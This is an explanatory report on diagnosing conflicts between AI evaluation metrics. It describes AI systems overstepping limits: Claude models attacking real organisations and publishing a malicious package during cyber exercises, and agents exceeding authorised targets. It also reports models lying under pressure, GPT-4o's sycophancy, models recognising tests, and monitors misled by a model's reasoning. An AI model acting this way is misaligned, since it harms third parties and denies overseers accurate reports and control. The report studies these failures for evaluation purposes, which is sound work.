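A refusal in chat predicts safer action, but only weakly for some models. Qwen's rate of unsafe calls is only ten percentage points lower when it refuses in chat. Command R's low rates of unsafe calls are less reassuring than they look, because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests and all of those calls were unsafe.

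The prompts with tools also mentioned specific tools, so the wording changed along with the model's abilities. Counting statements of inability as refusals would exaggerate the conflict. A model without tools may reply that it cannot access patient records, but this no longer applies once it has a suitable tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore counts such replies as non-refusals unless they also object to the harm.

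Gupta and colleagues also averaged each model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless chat prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as a refusal signal. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker in conversations with tools than in chat. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. But the weaker signal is only part of the cause. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool.

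### Self-reports and behaviour

Earlier studies found that models' descriptions of themselves predict their behaviour poorly, though the descriptions are easy to collect and can look convincingly consistent. Most of those studies, however, used personality questionnaires written for people. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, built a questionnaire around things language models do, such as refusing too much or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered its 300 items 30 times, and 151 people and a panel of LLM judges rated 2,500 samples of the models' behaviour.

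The self-reports were reliable but barely related to what people observed, with an average correlation of 0.09. Ratings by people and LLM judges correlated much more strongly, at 0.51, so the behaviour was not simply too hard to rate. Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings. On responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. An evaluator who checked these self-reports only against LLM judges would therefore have found them more accurate than one who checked them against human ratings.

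*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) matched the questions more closely to the behaviour by turning questionnaire statements into scenarios. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of a seven-point scale of impulsiveness, yet most acted impulsively in the scenarios. This comparison alone is not decisive, because a self-rating of 3 out of 7 and a scenario score of over 50% are on different scales. Stronger evidence is that the self-ratings often failed to predict which models were more impulsive.

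Part of the gap between models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour may come from how researchers question them. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) notes that earlier studies gave the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, and it tests whether a shared conversation, a more specific questionnaire or an assigned persona makes a difference. A perfect match would be an unrealistic standard, since even for people, the study's more specific questionnaire predicts behaviour with a correlation of only about 0.47.

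Studies of internal states suggest that the questionnaire is not the only source of the problem. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), researchers altered models' internal activity to change their attitude to risk. Each alteration mostly affected whichever measure it was derived from, self-reports or behaviour, and the two kinds of alteration were nearly unrelated. Training a model to describe itself as careful could therefore leave its decisions largely unchanged.

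### Honesty and accuracy

An ordinary test of factual accuracy can't distinguish a lie from a mistake. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to mislead. Each of the 1,500 examples has a proposition with a known answer, a prompt that gives the model an incentive to misstate it, and neutral questions about the same fact. The model answers the neutral questions several times, and a consistent answer counts as its belief. An LLM judge extracts the belief and the statement made under pressure, and a program compares them.

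Take the proposition that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true.

| Neutral answer | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Yes | No |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | No | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Above 5% | No | No |

In the last row, the pressured statement is true but still counts as a lie because it contradicts the model's belief.

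The ten models in the main comparison lied at rates ranging from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Presenting the gain in accuracy as a gain in honesty would be safetywashing, which means passing off an improvement in capability as an improvement in safety.

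The honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so an evasive answer counts the same as an honest one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 73.4%, but no model in the comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of its score must come from examples where it evaded the question, refused or had no consistent belief. Small differences between models mean little, because the automatic verdicts matched manual labels on only 86.4% of 150 checked examples.

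Some of the prompts test obedience as much as honesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises six types, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. A model that complies may mislead the public while doing what its user asked. This is harmful but different from deceiving the user, and only separate results for each prompt type can show which a model does.

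Later work supports treating honesty as separate from ability. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) puts the rate of yielding to pressure in a MASK-style experiment at about 83% and reports that neither scale nor stronger reasoning guaranteed honesty. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), changing the internal activations of Llama-3.3-70B raised its honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest on known facts and smaller on statistics, so the overall score overstates how widely the improvement applied.

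We know less about whether MASK predicts deception elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) found no significant relationship between 12 models' MASK scores and how often they won a game as a secret impostor. This is weak evidence that MASK fails to predict deception, because win rate reflects skill at deceiving, while MASK measures willingness to lie.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence the company had before the launch.

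| Source | Result before launch |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good, including on behaviour |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers who talked with the model | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of the testers' impressions alone, and chose to launch it mainly because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about a day.

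The A/B test was less independent than it looked because the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests also used ratings of this kind. This overlap resembles the metric interference found in machine translation, and it may have led the test to reward any extra agreeableness that came from training on the ratings. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new reward may have contributed to the model's behaviour by weakening the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

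The expert testers did not identify the sycophancy either. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, but the testers complained about tone and style. The company doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so we can't tell from this case how reliable such impressions are. Still, the testers noticed something that didn't appear in the other evidence, and checking their conversations for specific faults might have revealed the sycophancy.

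OpenAI announced that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, promised to give interactive testing more weight, and planned an optional trial phase before some releases in which users could give feedback.

### When a model recognises a test

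Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It can make a good test score and poor conduct in use compatible, even if both measurements are accurate. Let *r* be the rate of harmful behaviour when a model takes its situation for a test, and *u* the rate when it takes the situation for real use. If it recognises a share *t* of tests and mistakes a share *m* of real tasks for tests, then

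Harm rate in tests = *tr* + (1 − *t*)*u*

Harm rate in use = *mr* + (1 − *m*)*u*

Suppose a model behaves harmfully 1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 20% of the time otherwise. If it correctly identifies 90% of tests and 90% of real tasks, its harm rate is 2.9% in tests and 18.1% in real use. If the model is instead more harmful when it thinks it is being tested, with the 1% and 20% rates reversed, the two results swap and the tests overstate the danger.

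*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use. The models read 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and answered questions such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families.

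These figures measure what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The figures also depend on the method: a set of questions that worked well for one model lowered another's AUC by up to 0.08, and scores varied with which model had written the real-use records. A model's internal activity can provide evidence without anyone asking it a question. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real-use prompts in each of the six models it studied. But the classifier may have detected differences in style, so this result does not establish that the models treated the prompts as tests.

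Developers also count how often a model says it is being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's safety report (system card) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where that rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic declined to publish full results from one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised the tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, released in 2026, did better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures and said significantly more often that it was being tested. Awareness of the tests may partly explain the better results, but how much is unclear from these two trends alone.

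After its agents broke into an outside company's systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra could still fail occasionally, since a model that fails 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 of 100 independent trials. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that in a simulation with over 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol.

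The simulation used realistic work, so its result is more relevant to actual use. But the system card reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If some of the flags depended on that reasoning, part of the drop could have come from misbehaviour becoming harder to detect. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

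### What transcripts revealed about Claude

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, an automated assessment had rated its level of misaligned behaviour as low, and Anthropic described that level as similar to Claude Opus 4.8's. But the system card also reported that the model sometimes took reckless actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal states suggested it was aware of overstepping. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated an earlier judgment that the closely related Fable 5 posed "very low alignment risk".

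Six days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. A fourth incident came to light in August. In the exercises, the models had to break into a fictional company's system and find a hidden piece of information. Their prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

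Anthropic first attributed the cybersecurity incidents mainly to operational error, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. Investigators then read the transcripts more closely, paused them partway through to ask the model questions, replayed them with altered evidence and examined the model's internal states. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and wrote that it should not have relied on what Claude said it believed.

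They found that Mythos 5 had explained away signs that its surroundings were real. When fresh copies of the model saw each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original transcript, the model clearly identified such evidence in about 1% of its actions. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the fresh copies had to say whether each result was real and the original model often didn't address the question. But the original model also described 72% of the results as part of the simulation, so its failure to comment doesn't fully explain the gap.

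In the replays, the model's statements about whether its target was real had little effect on its actions. Shortly before the model committed to publishing the package, investigators added evidence that the environment was real. The share of replays in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model continued about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package there.

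Claude Opus 4.7 also attacked a real company, but for a different reason. It recognised that the company was real and assumed that the exercise included it. The model acted against the target in 69% of replays, and in 67% when given more evidence that the company was real. A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. A score that counted attacks on real systems would not distinguish between the two models' failures, although fixing one requires better judgment of evidence and fixing the other requires more care about permission.

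Transcripts can also mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that looks for dangerous conduct, flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning but only about 1% when it could, because it accepted the claim in the reasoning that everything was simulated. In 19% of the actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into text indicated that the environment was real. This evidence is suggestive at best, because such tools can invent explanations.

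The investigation also found that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra training tasks that taught the model to respect boundaries. The version without those tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, within the normal variation between training runs, but employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released that version and now considers removing the tasks a mistake. It had let employees' impressions outweigh a small warning in the scores, whereas OpenAI had given people's impressions too little weight with GPT-4o.

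By September, Anthropic had raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Are the gaps only products of the prompts?

A sceptic can argue, with substantial evidence, that such gaps reflect prompts and test design more than the models. In *Mind the GAP*, changing the system prompt raised the share of conversations without a forbidden call from 16% to 73% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 95% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gemma made unsafe calls after refusing in chat at a rate of 25%, which safety reminders cut to 3%.

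A prompt encouraging DeepSeek V3.2 to use tools unexpectedly raised its share of safe conversations from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model made fewer tool calls of any kind. No model in these studies has a single rate of unsafe action that holds across prompts, so developers should not report one rate as if it applied to all of them.

Every product runs with some prompt, and the neutral one in *Mind the GAP* told the model only to use the available tools to help the user. Prompts also don't explain the differences between models. With the same safety instructions, the share of conversations without a forbidden tool call ranged from 38% for DeepSeek to 95% for Claude. Naming the tools in a request, instead of describing only a goal, significantly changed the results for just one of the six models.

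The objection is stronger for staged replications. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulated test and recorded a severely harmful action in 82% of runs by Mythos 5, 31% by Opus 5 and 33% by Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had correctly said that at least part of the situation was fake. The automated tester was also trying to provoke misconduct. We therefore cannot infer from these rates how often the models would do harm in real use, though the large gap between Mythos 5 and its successors under the same conditions is probably real.

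A disposition can be stable and still depend on circumstances. In Opus 4.7's response to permission, for example, changing one kind of evidence changed its conduct, while changing another did not. Investigators needed many replays to establish this, because a single transcript can mislead in either direction. In one incident, an unreleased research model recognised a real company and stopped its attack, which looks like good judgment. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further set of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time. If its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

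## When is the disagreement due to the metric, the labels or chance?

A disagreement between metrics is not evidence against a model if it is no larger than the metrics' random errors would produce. Metrics can also disagree because their scores use different scales, because one of them does not work for the language or task, or because the reference labels are wrong. An evaluator can test for most of these causes with outputs the model has already produced.

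### How often accurate judges disagree

Suppose two judges label the same outputs as acceptable or unacceptable. Each is wrong on 10% of them, and their errors are independent and do not favour either verdict. The judges disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. Only the first is wrong on 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the outputs, and only the second is wrong on another 9%, so they disagree on 18%. Both are wrong on 1%, where they agree because each output has only one wrong verdict.

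For error rates e₁ and e₂,

Disagreement = e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁) = e₁ + e₂ − 2e₁e₂.

Two judges who are wrong on 5% and 20% of cases disagree on 23% of them, and the less accurate judge is wrong in 83% of those disagreements (0.19/0.23). Shared errors reduce disagreement without making the judges more accurate. If the errors of the two judges with 10% error rates had a correlation of 0.5, the judges would disagree on only 9% of outputs.

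The fixed-sentence and free-text tests for misgendering conflicted on 20.2% of instances. Two tests of the same behaviour would conflict that often if each were independently wrong on 11.4% of instances. An evaluator therefore needs to know how often each test is wrong before concluding from the conflict rate that they measure different things.

Metrics can also disagree because a model's answers change between runs. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) repeated a test in which models had to reject flawed items. On one group of 18 flawed items, Claude Opus 5 rejected nine in the first run and eight in the second, but it gave the same verdict in both runs on only 11. On the 18 matching items without a flaw, it gave the same verdict every time. If one metric had scored the first run and another the second, they could have conflicted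 on seven of the 18 flawed items without either being wrong. Evaluators should therefore apply both metrics to the same saved outputs.

### How noise lowers a correlation

Random error also weakens correlations. The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between cases. Evaluators often estimate it by measuring twice, for instance with two annotators, and correlating the results. Independent errors make each score vary more but do not make the two scores vary together, so they lower the correlation. Spearman's attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

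observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

Two metrics with reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6 would correlate at only 0.69 (the square root of 0.8 × 0.6) even if they measured exactly the same quality. An observed correlation of 0.65 would therefore imply a true correlation of about 0.94 (0.65/0.69).

Human ratings can be unreliable enough to limit how well any metric correlates with them. Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*, had two native speakers rate translations into each of six Indian languages. The two raters' average scores correlated at 0.87 for Telugu but at only 0.44 for Marathi. The study compared metrics with the mean of the two ratings, which is more reliable than either rating alone. If *r* is the correlation between two raters, the reliability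 of their mean is 2*r*/(1 + *r*), or 0.93 for Telugu and 0.61 for Marathi. Even an error-free metric could then correlate with the human scores at no more than 0.96 in Telugu and 0.78 in Marathi, so a correlation of 0.7 would be a much better result in Marathi than in Telugu. The researchers had already dropped the samples on which the raters disagreed most, so the full set of ratings was less reliable than these figures suggest.

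Noise rarely explains a correlation near zero. In the PET study, Dice and volume error in millilitres had a correlation of −0.08. Noise could have weakened a true correlation of −0.8 to this value only if both metrics had a reliability of about 0.1.

The correction can also produce an impossible correlation, above 1. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, for example, an observed correlation of 0.75 would be corrected to 1.08. In that case, either the reliability estimates are too low or the two metrics share some of their errors, which raises the observed correlation.

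### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether discordant cases pass more often on one metric than on the other. Let *b* be the number that pass only on the first metric and *c* the number that pass only on the second. If each discordant case is equally likely to pass on either metric, *b* is distributed like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with two methods and 20 tasks. The new method fixes eight of the old one's errors and breaks one of its right answers. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to one is 2 × (9 + 1)/512 = 0.039. The 11 tasks on which the methods agree do not enter the calculation. With 25 or more discordant cases, *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses an approximation:

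χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

A χ² above 3.84 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. Among the patients scanned with the prostate-cancer tracer, 62 passed only on volume and 12 only on Dice. That gives a χ² of 32.4 and a p-value below 0.0000001, so chance is very unlikely to explain the imbalance. The result shows that the pass mark for Dice was harder to reach in those scans than the one for volume, but not which metric was right about a given patient.

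Random errors can also make disagreements fall mostly in one direction if one judge makes more of them. Suppose 900 of 1,000 outputs are truly acceptable, and two judges are wrong at random on 5% and 20% of the outputs. The less accurate judge would reject about 175 outputs that the other accepts, and the more accurate judge would reject about 55 that the other accepts. McNemar's test would easily detect this imbalance, and the less accurate judge would look stricter although it has no bias. It rejects more because most outputs are acceptable, so most of its errors are wrongful rejections.

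The test has little power when there are few discordant cases. Even if all of them fall on one side, five cases give a p-value of 0.0625, so it takes at least six to get below 0.05. But a single reply that gives working instructions for a weapon is a failure regardless of the p-value.

### The danger of many comparisons

An evaluator who tests all 45 pairs of ten metrics will probably find a statistically significant conflict by chance. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰).

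The simplest way to correct for multiple tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Signs of Struggle* (2025) compared three classifiers in pairs, so its threshold fell from 0.05 to 0.0167. The three p-values were 0.0046, 0.0637 and 0.3424, and only 0.0046 was below the threshold. Holm's method is less strict but puts the same limit on the chance of any false positive. It compares the smallest of *m* p-values with 0.05/*m*, the next with 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

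A correction for multiple comparisons has to count every comparison the evaluator looked at, including those left out of the report. The study that retested Opus 5 applied Holm's method to all 40 of its main McNemar tests, and separately to the 28 that the researchers had specified in writing before collecting the main data. These corrections make it easier to miss a small but real conflict. With enough data, it is better to look for conflicts in one half of the cases and test the most interesting one in the other half.

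### Scores on different scales

In *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models answer 11,515 questions from Reddit and compared the answers with summaries of people's replies. Every model scored above 99% on cosine similarity and below 8% on BLEU-1, which measures single-word overlap. The researchers call this a paradox and conclude that the models preserve the meaning but use different words.

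| Model | Cosine similarity | Rank | BLEU-1 | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 99.51% | 1 | 6.17% | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.47% | 2 | 7.58% | 1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.20% | 3 | 0.57% | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.10% | 4 | 3.71% | 3 |

Percentages on the two metrics mean different things, so the gap of over 90 points is not a conflict. Mistral and Llama rank above the other two models on both metrics.

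The high cosine scores are also weak evidence of shared meaning. One question asked for the strangest unsolved mystery. The reference mentioned the pyramids, several disappearances and a missing TV remote. Gemma's answer named Amelia Earhart, whom the reference did not mention, and scored 99.52%. A list of office words scored 97.95% against a description of the kinds of reply people gave. A separate classifier labeled 86% to 90% of the answers as neither following from the reference nor contradicting it. Scores close to 99% may therefore be normal for any two English texts on roughly the same subject.

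BLEU-1 has the opposite problem because it penalizes answers shorter than their references, and the prompt limited answers to fewer than 50 words. The Earhart answer has 15 words and its reference has 39, so the penalty alone removes about 80% of the answer's score.

To make such scores comparable, an evaluator can measure a floor and a ceiling for each metric. The floor could be the average score of answers paired with the reference for a different question, and the ceiling the average score of good human paraphrases. Then

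Rescaled score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the floor for cosine similarity were 98.5% and the ceiling 99.9%, a score of 99.2% would be rescaled to 0.5. Two metrics would really conflict if an answer scored close to the ceiling on one and close to the floor on the other.

### Metrics outside their training domain

A metric that works in one language may fail in another. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) measures how closely the automatic metrics for the 2025 translation contest agreed with one another on about 14,000 paragraph scores per language pair. Two of the metrics were LLM judges, based on GPT-4.1 and Command A.

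| English to | GPT-4.1 judge and xCOMET | GPT-4.1 and Command A judges | xCOMET and MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Czech | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Marathi | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
| Bhojpuri | −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Maasai | −0.09 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

These correlations cover all the systems, so a fault in one system cannot explain the collapse in the last three rows. The translations were also different enough to tell apart, at least in Bhojpuri, where scores on chrF++, a metric of shared character sequences and words, ranged from 2 to 41.

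With more than two metrics, the correlations between them can show which one is probably wrong. In Marathi, xCOMET's correlations with the other four metrics were between 0.03 and 0.32, while those four correlated with one another at 0.60 to 0.79. xCOMET is therefore the most likely to be wrong, although the other four might share an error. No single metric stands out as clearly in Maasai.

A faulty metric and a model failure can also occur together. Kocmi and colleagues warn that metrics that don't use a reference translation can give high scores to fluent text in the wrong language, so they named the target language in the judges' instructions. If some systems wrote Hindi when asked for Bhojpuri, the judges would probably mark them down, but other metrics might not. Checking the language of the outputs would show whether this happened.

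When metrics disagree about only one system, the problem is probably in that system. For Serbian in Latin script, the judges gave the translation model NLLB 0.8 and 0.1 points out of 100, while no other system scored below 25. NLLB was not last on xCOMET. It probably wrote in Cyrillic, a real failure for this task that its xCOMET score hardly reflected.

For Bhojpuri and Maasai, the organisers ranked the systems by chrF++ alone, although they acknowledge it matches human judgment poorly. Marathi had no reference translations, which chrF++ requires, so they had to keep the other metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT, which led almost every other automatic ranking, came 21st of 35 in Bhojpuri. It may be weak in that language, or the other metrics may have scored it too highly elsewhere. We can't tell which from the ranking, because the language and the metric changed together.

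### When the human reference is unreliable

In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) tested the usual assumption that when a metric and a person disagree, the metric is wrong. They treated one set of expert annotations as the truth and ranked other human annotators and automatic metrics by how well they matched it. One measure was pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs of translations of the same sentence that an annotator or metric orders as the experts did, or correctly calls a tie.

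On English–German translations from 2022, two further sets of expert annotations had pairwise accuracies of 55.6% and 61.1%. Two versions of the metric MetricX fell between them, at 57.6% and 59.3%. In the 2023 and 2024 data, most of the human annotators ranked below several metrics.

Proietti and colleagues give several reasons not to conclude that metrics are now as good as people. The human annotators gave scores in whole steps, which pairwise accuracy may penalise. Unclear guidelines or the annotators' limited ability may have made some annotations unreliable, and one test set contained only 145 segments. A metric that never saw the source text did better on pairwise accuracy than one of the human annotators, which suggests that the translations may have been too easy to judge. Finally, a metric can match the experts closely by imitating their particular habits.

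An investigator should measure how often people disagree with each other before counting a metric's disagreements with them as errors. If two careful annotators differ on 40% of pairs, a metric differing from one of them on 42% is not evidence that the metric is especially weak.

### Near-ties

Rankings exaggerate disagreement when many outputs are almost equally good. Suppose an expert gives three translations penalties of 0, −1 and −25, and a metric scores them 0.89, 0.90 and 0.20. The metric reverses the first two, which hardly differ, but correctly gives the terrible one a much lower score. Its pairwise accuracy is still only two out of three.

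In *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) propose Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), a measure that accounts for the size of score differences. For every pair of translations of the same sentence, PDP calculates the difference in human scores and the difference in metric scores. It then calculates one Pearson correlation between the two sets of differences across all such pairs in the test set. In the example, PDP is 0.999 because the reversed pair contributes almost nothing.

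Human annotators appear weak partly because pairwise accuracy treats tiny differences like large ones. On English–German translations from 2023, two repeat sets of human annotations ranked fifth and eighth by a version of pairwise accuracy but first and second by PDP. On the 2024 data, a metric that used only the translation ranked sixth by pairwise accuracy and 16th of 26 by PDP.

PDP ranks people highest, which DiIanni and Deutsch count in its favour, so that ranking can't also be evidence that people are the better judges. PDP is also sensitive to a single extreme score, which has little effect on pairwise accuracy. An evaluator can use both measures, since low pairwise accuracy with high PDP suggests that most of the conflicts are near-ties.

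### Faulty tests in a coding benchmark

SWE-bench Verified was meant to have reliable labels, so three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks before OpenAI selected 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit of 138 of the selected tasks, which OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark.

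- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One task asked for a tool to read type hints, and its tests imported a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not request. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

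OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The FormInv audit similarly flagged rewordings that most models failed. When a test requires an unstated detail, a pass can be more suspicious than a failure. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes.

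The tests also accept wrong code. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used language models to write stricter tests and ran them on 11,041 solutions that 30 leading agents had produced and that had passed the original tests. These stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the solutions. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, dropping it to fifth place. In one example, 25 solutions failed because they did not convert non-text passwords, such as numbers, to text. The summary of that task does not mention such passwords, so a stricter test can also require something unstated. *TestJack* (2026), which audited a different set of solutions, refuted only 7.6% of those that had passed on SWE-bench Verified, but 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro.

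Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted solutions can cancel out in the average score. If an agent solves 70 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject 7 of its right solutions and accept 9 of its wrong ones, it scores 72%. That is close to the true 70%, but 16 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, and each could appear as a disagreement between the tests and a person who reads the code.

OpenAI no longer reports SWE-bench Verified scores or recommends SWE-bench Pro. In its audit of Pro, the auditors also disagreed. Of the 731 public tasks, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Others have since tried to repair Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) fixed some tasks and discarded others, leaving 642. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a separate repair that revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

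The code that reads a model's answers can also be wrong. *Auditing the Audit* (2026) found that an old scoring script could not read 56% of a Qwen model's answers on TruthfulQA and counted them all as incorrect. Changing the question format changed the style of the answers, and so changed how many the script could read. Part of the model's apparent sensitivity to format therefore came from the script.

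### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first, and the later ones need people or new data.

1. **Read some raw outputs and count the answers the scoring code could not read.** If there are many, repair the code and score the same outputs again.
2. **Repeat the measurement.** Run each metric twice on the same saved outputs, then score a second set of outputs from the same model. If repeat runs conflict as often as the two metrics do, chance is a sufficient explanation.
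3. **Put the scores on a common scale.** Use ranks, or a measured floor and ceiling. In segmentation, also try another matching threshold. A conflict that disappears was a product of the scale or the threshold.
4. **Calculate the disagreement to expect from noise.** Use the error rates for verdicts and the attenuation formula for correlations.
5. **Test whether the discordant cases lean one way.** Adjust for every comparison examined. A lean may mean that one metric is stricter or noisier, and an even split does not rule out real failures on both sides.
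6. **Compare several systems, and try each metric on cases with known answers in the same language and domain.** A conflict across all systems suggests a faulty metric, while one confined to a single system suggests a fault in that system.
7. **Have two people judge a mixture of discordant and concordant cases without seeing the scores.** Where both reject the reference label, correct it and score again. The concordant cases are necessary because two metrics can agree on a wrong label.
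8. **Repeat the comparison on new cases.** If the conflict persists and the reviewers judge the outputs to be bad, the model is failing. If they judge the outputs to be good, the metrics probably measure different things or one of them is too strict.

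## Which disagreements should trigger an investigation?

A disagreement between metrics is worth investigating when the failure it suggests would be serious, or when a lesser failure is probably real. Six criteria help an evaluator judge this. Together they form a triage rule based on a synthesis of the available evidence, but the rule is not an established standard and has not been tested as a whole.

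### Six criteria for triage

| Criterion | Higher priority | Lower priority |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | The failure could injure someone or expose private data | The failure would be a nuisance |
| Direction | The average passes and a direct check of an output fails | The average fails and the direct check passes |
| Concentration | The discordant cases cluster in one subgroup | They are spread evenly |
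| Persistence | The conflict returns on fresh data | It has appeared once |
| Independence | The metrics make errors for different reasons | They share a formula, labels or a type of judge |
| Recent optimisation | Developers have just tuned the model for the metric that passes | Neither metric played a part in development |

Severity alone can justify an investigation, even when the failure is unlikely to be real. An investigation is worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that the failure is real, *H* is the harm it would do, and *c* is the cost of investigating. A 2% chance of a failure that would cost $1 million justifies spending up to $20,000, while a 50% chance of one that would cost $1,000 justifies only $500. The other five criteria mostly help to estimate *p*.

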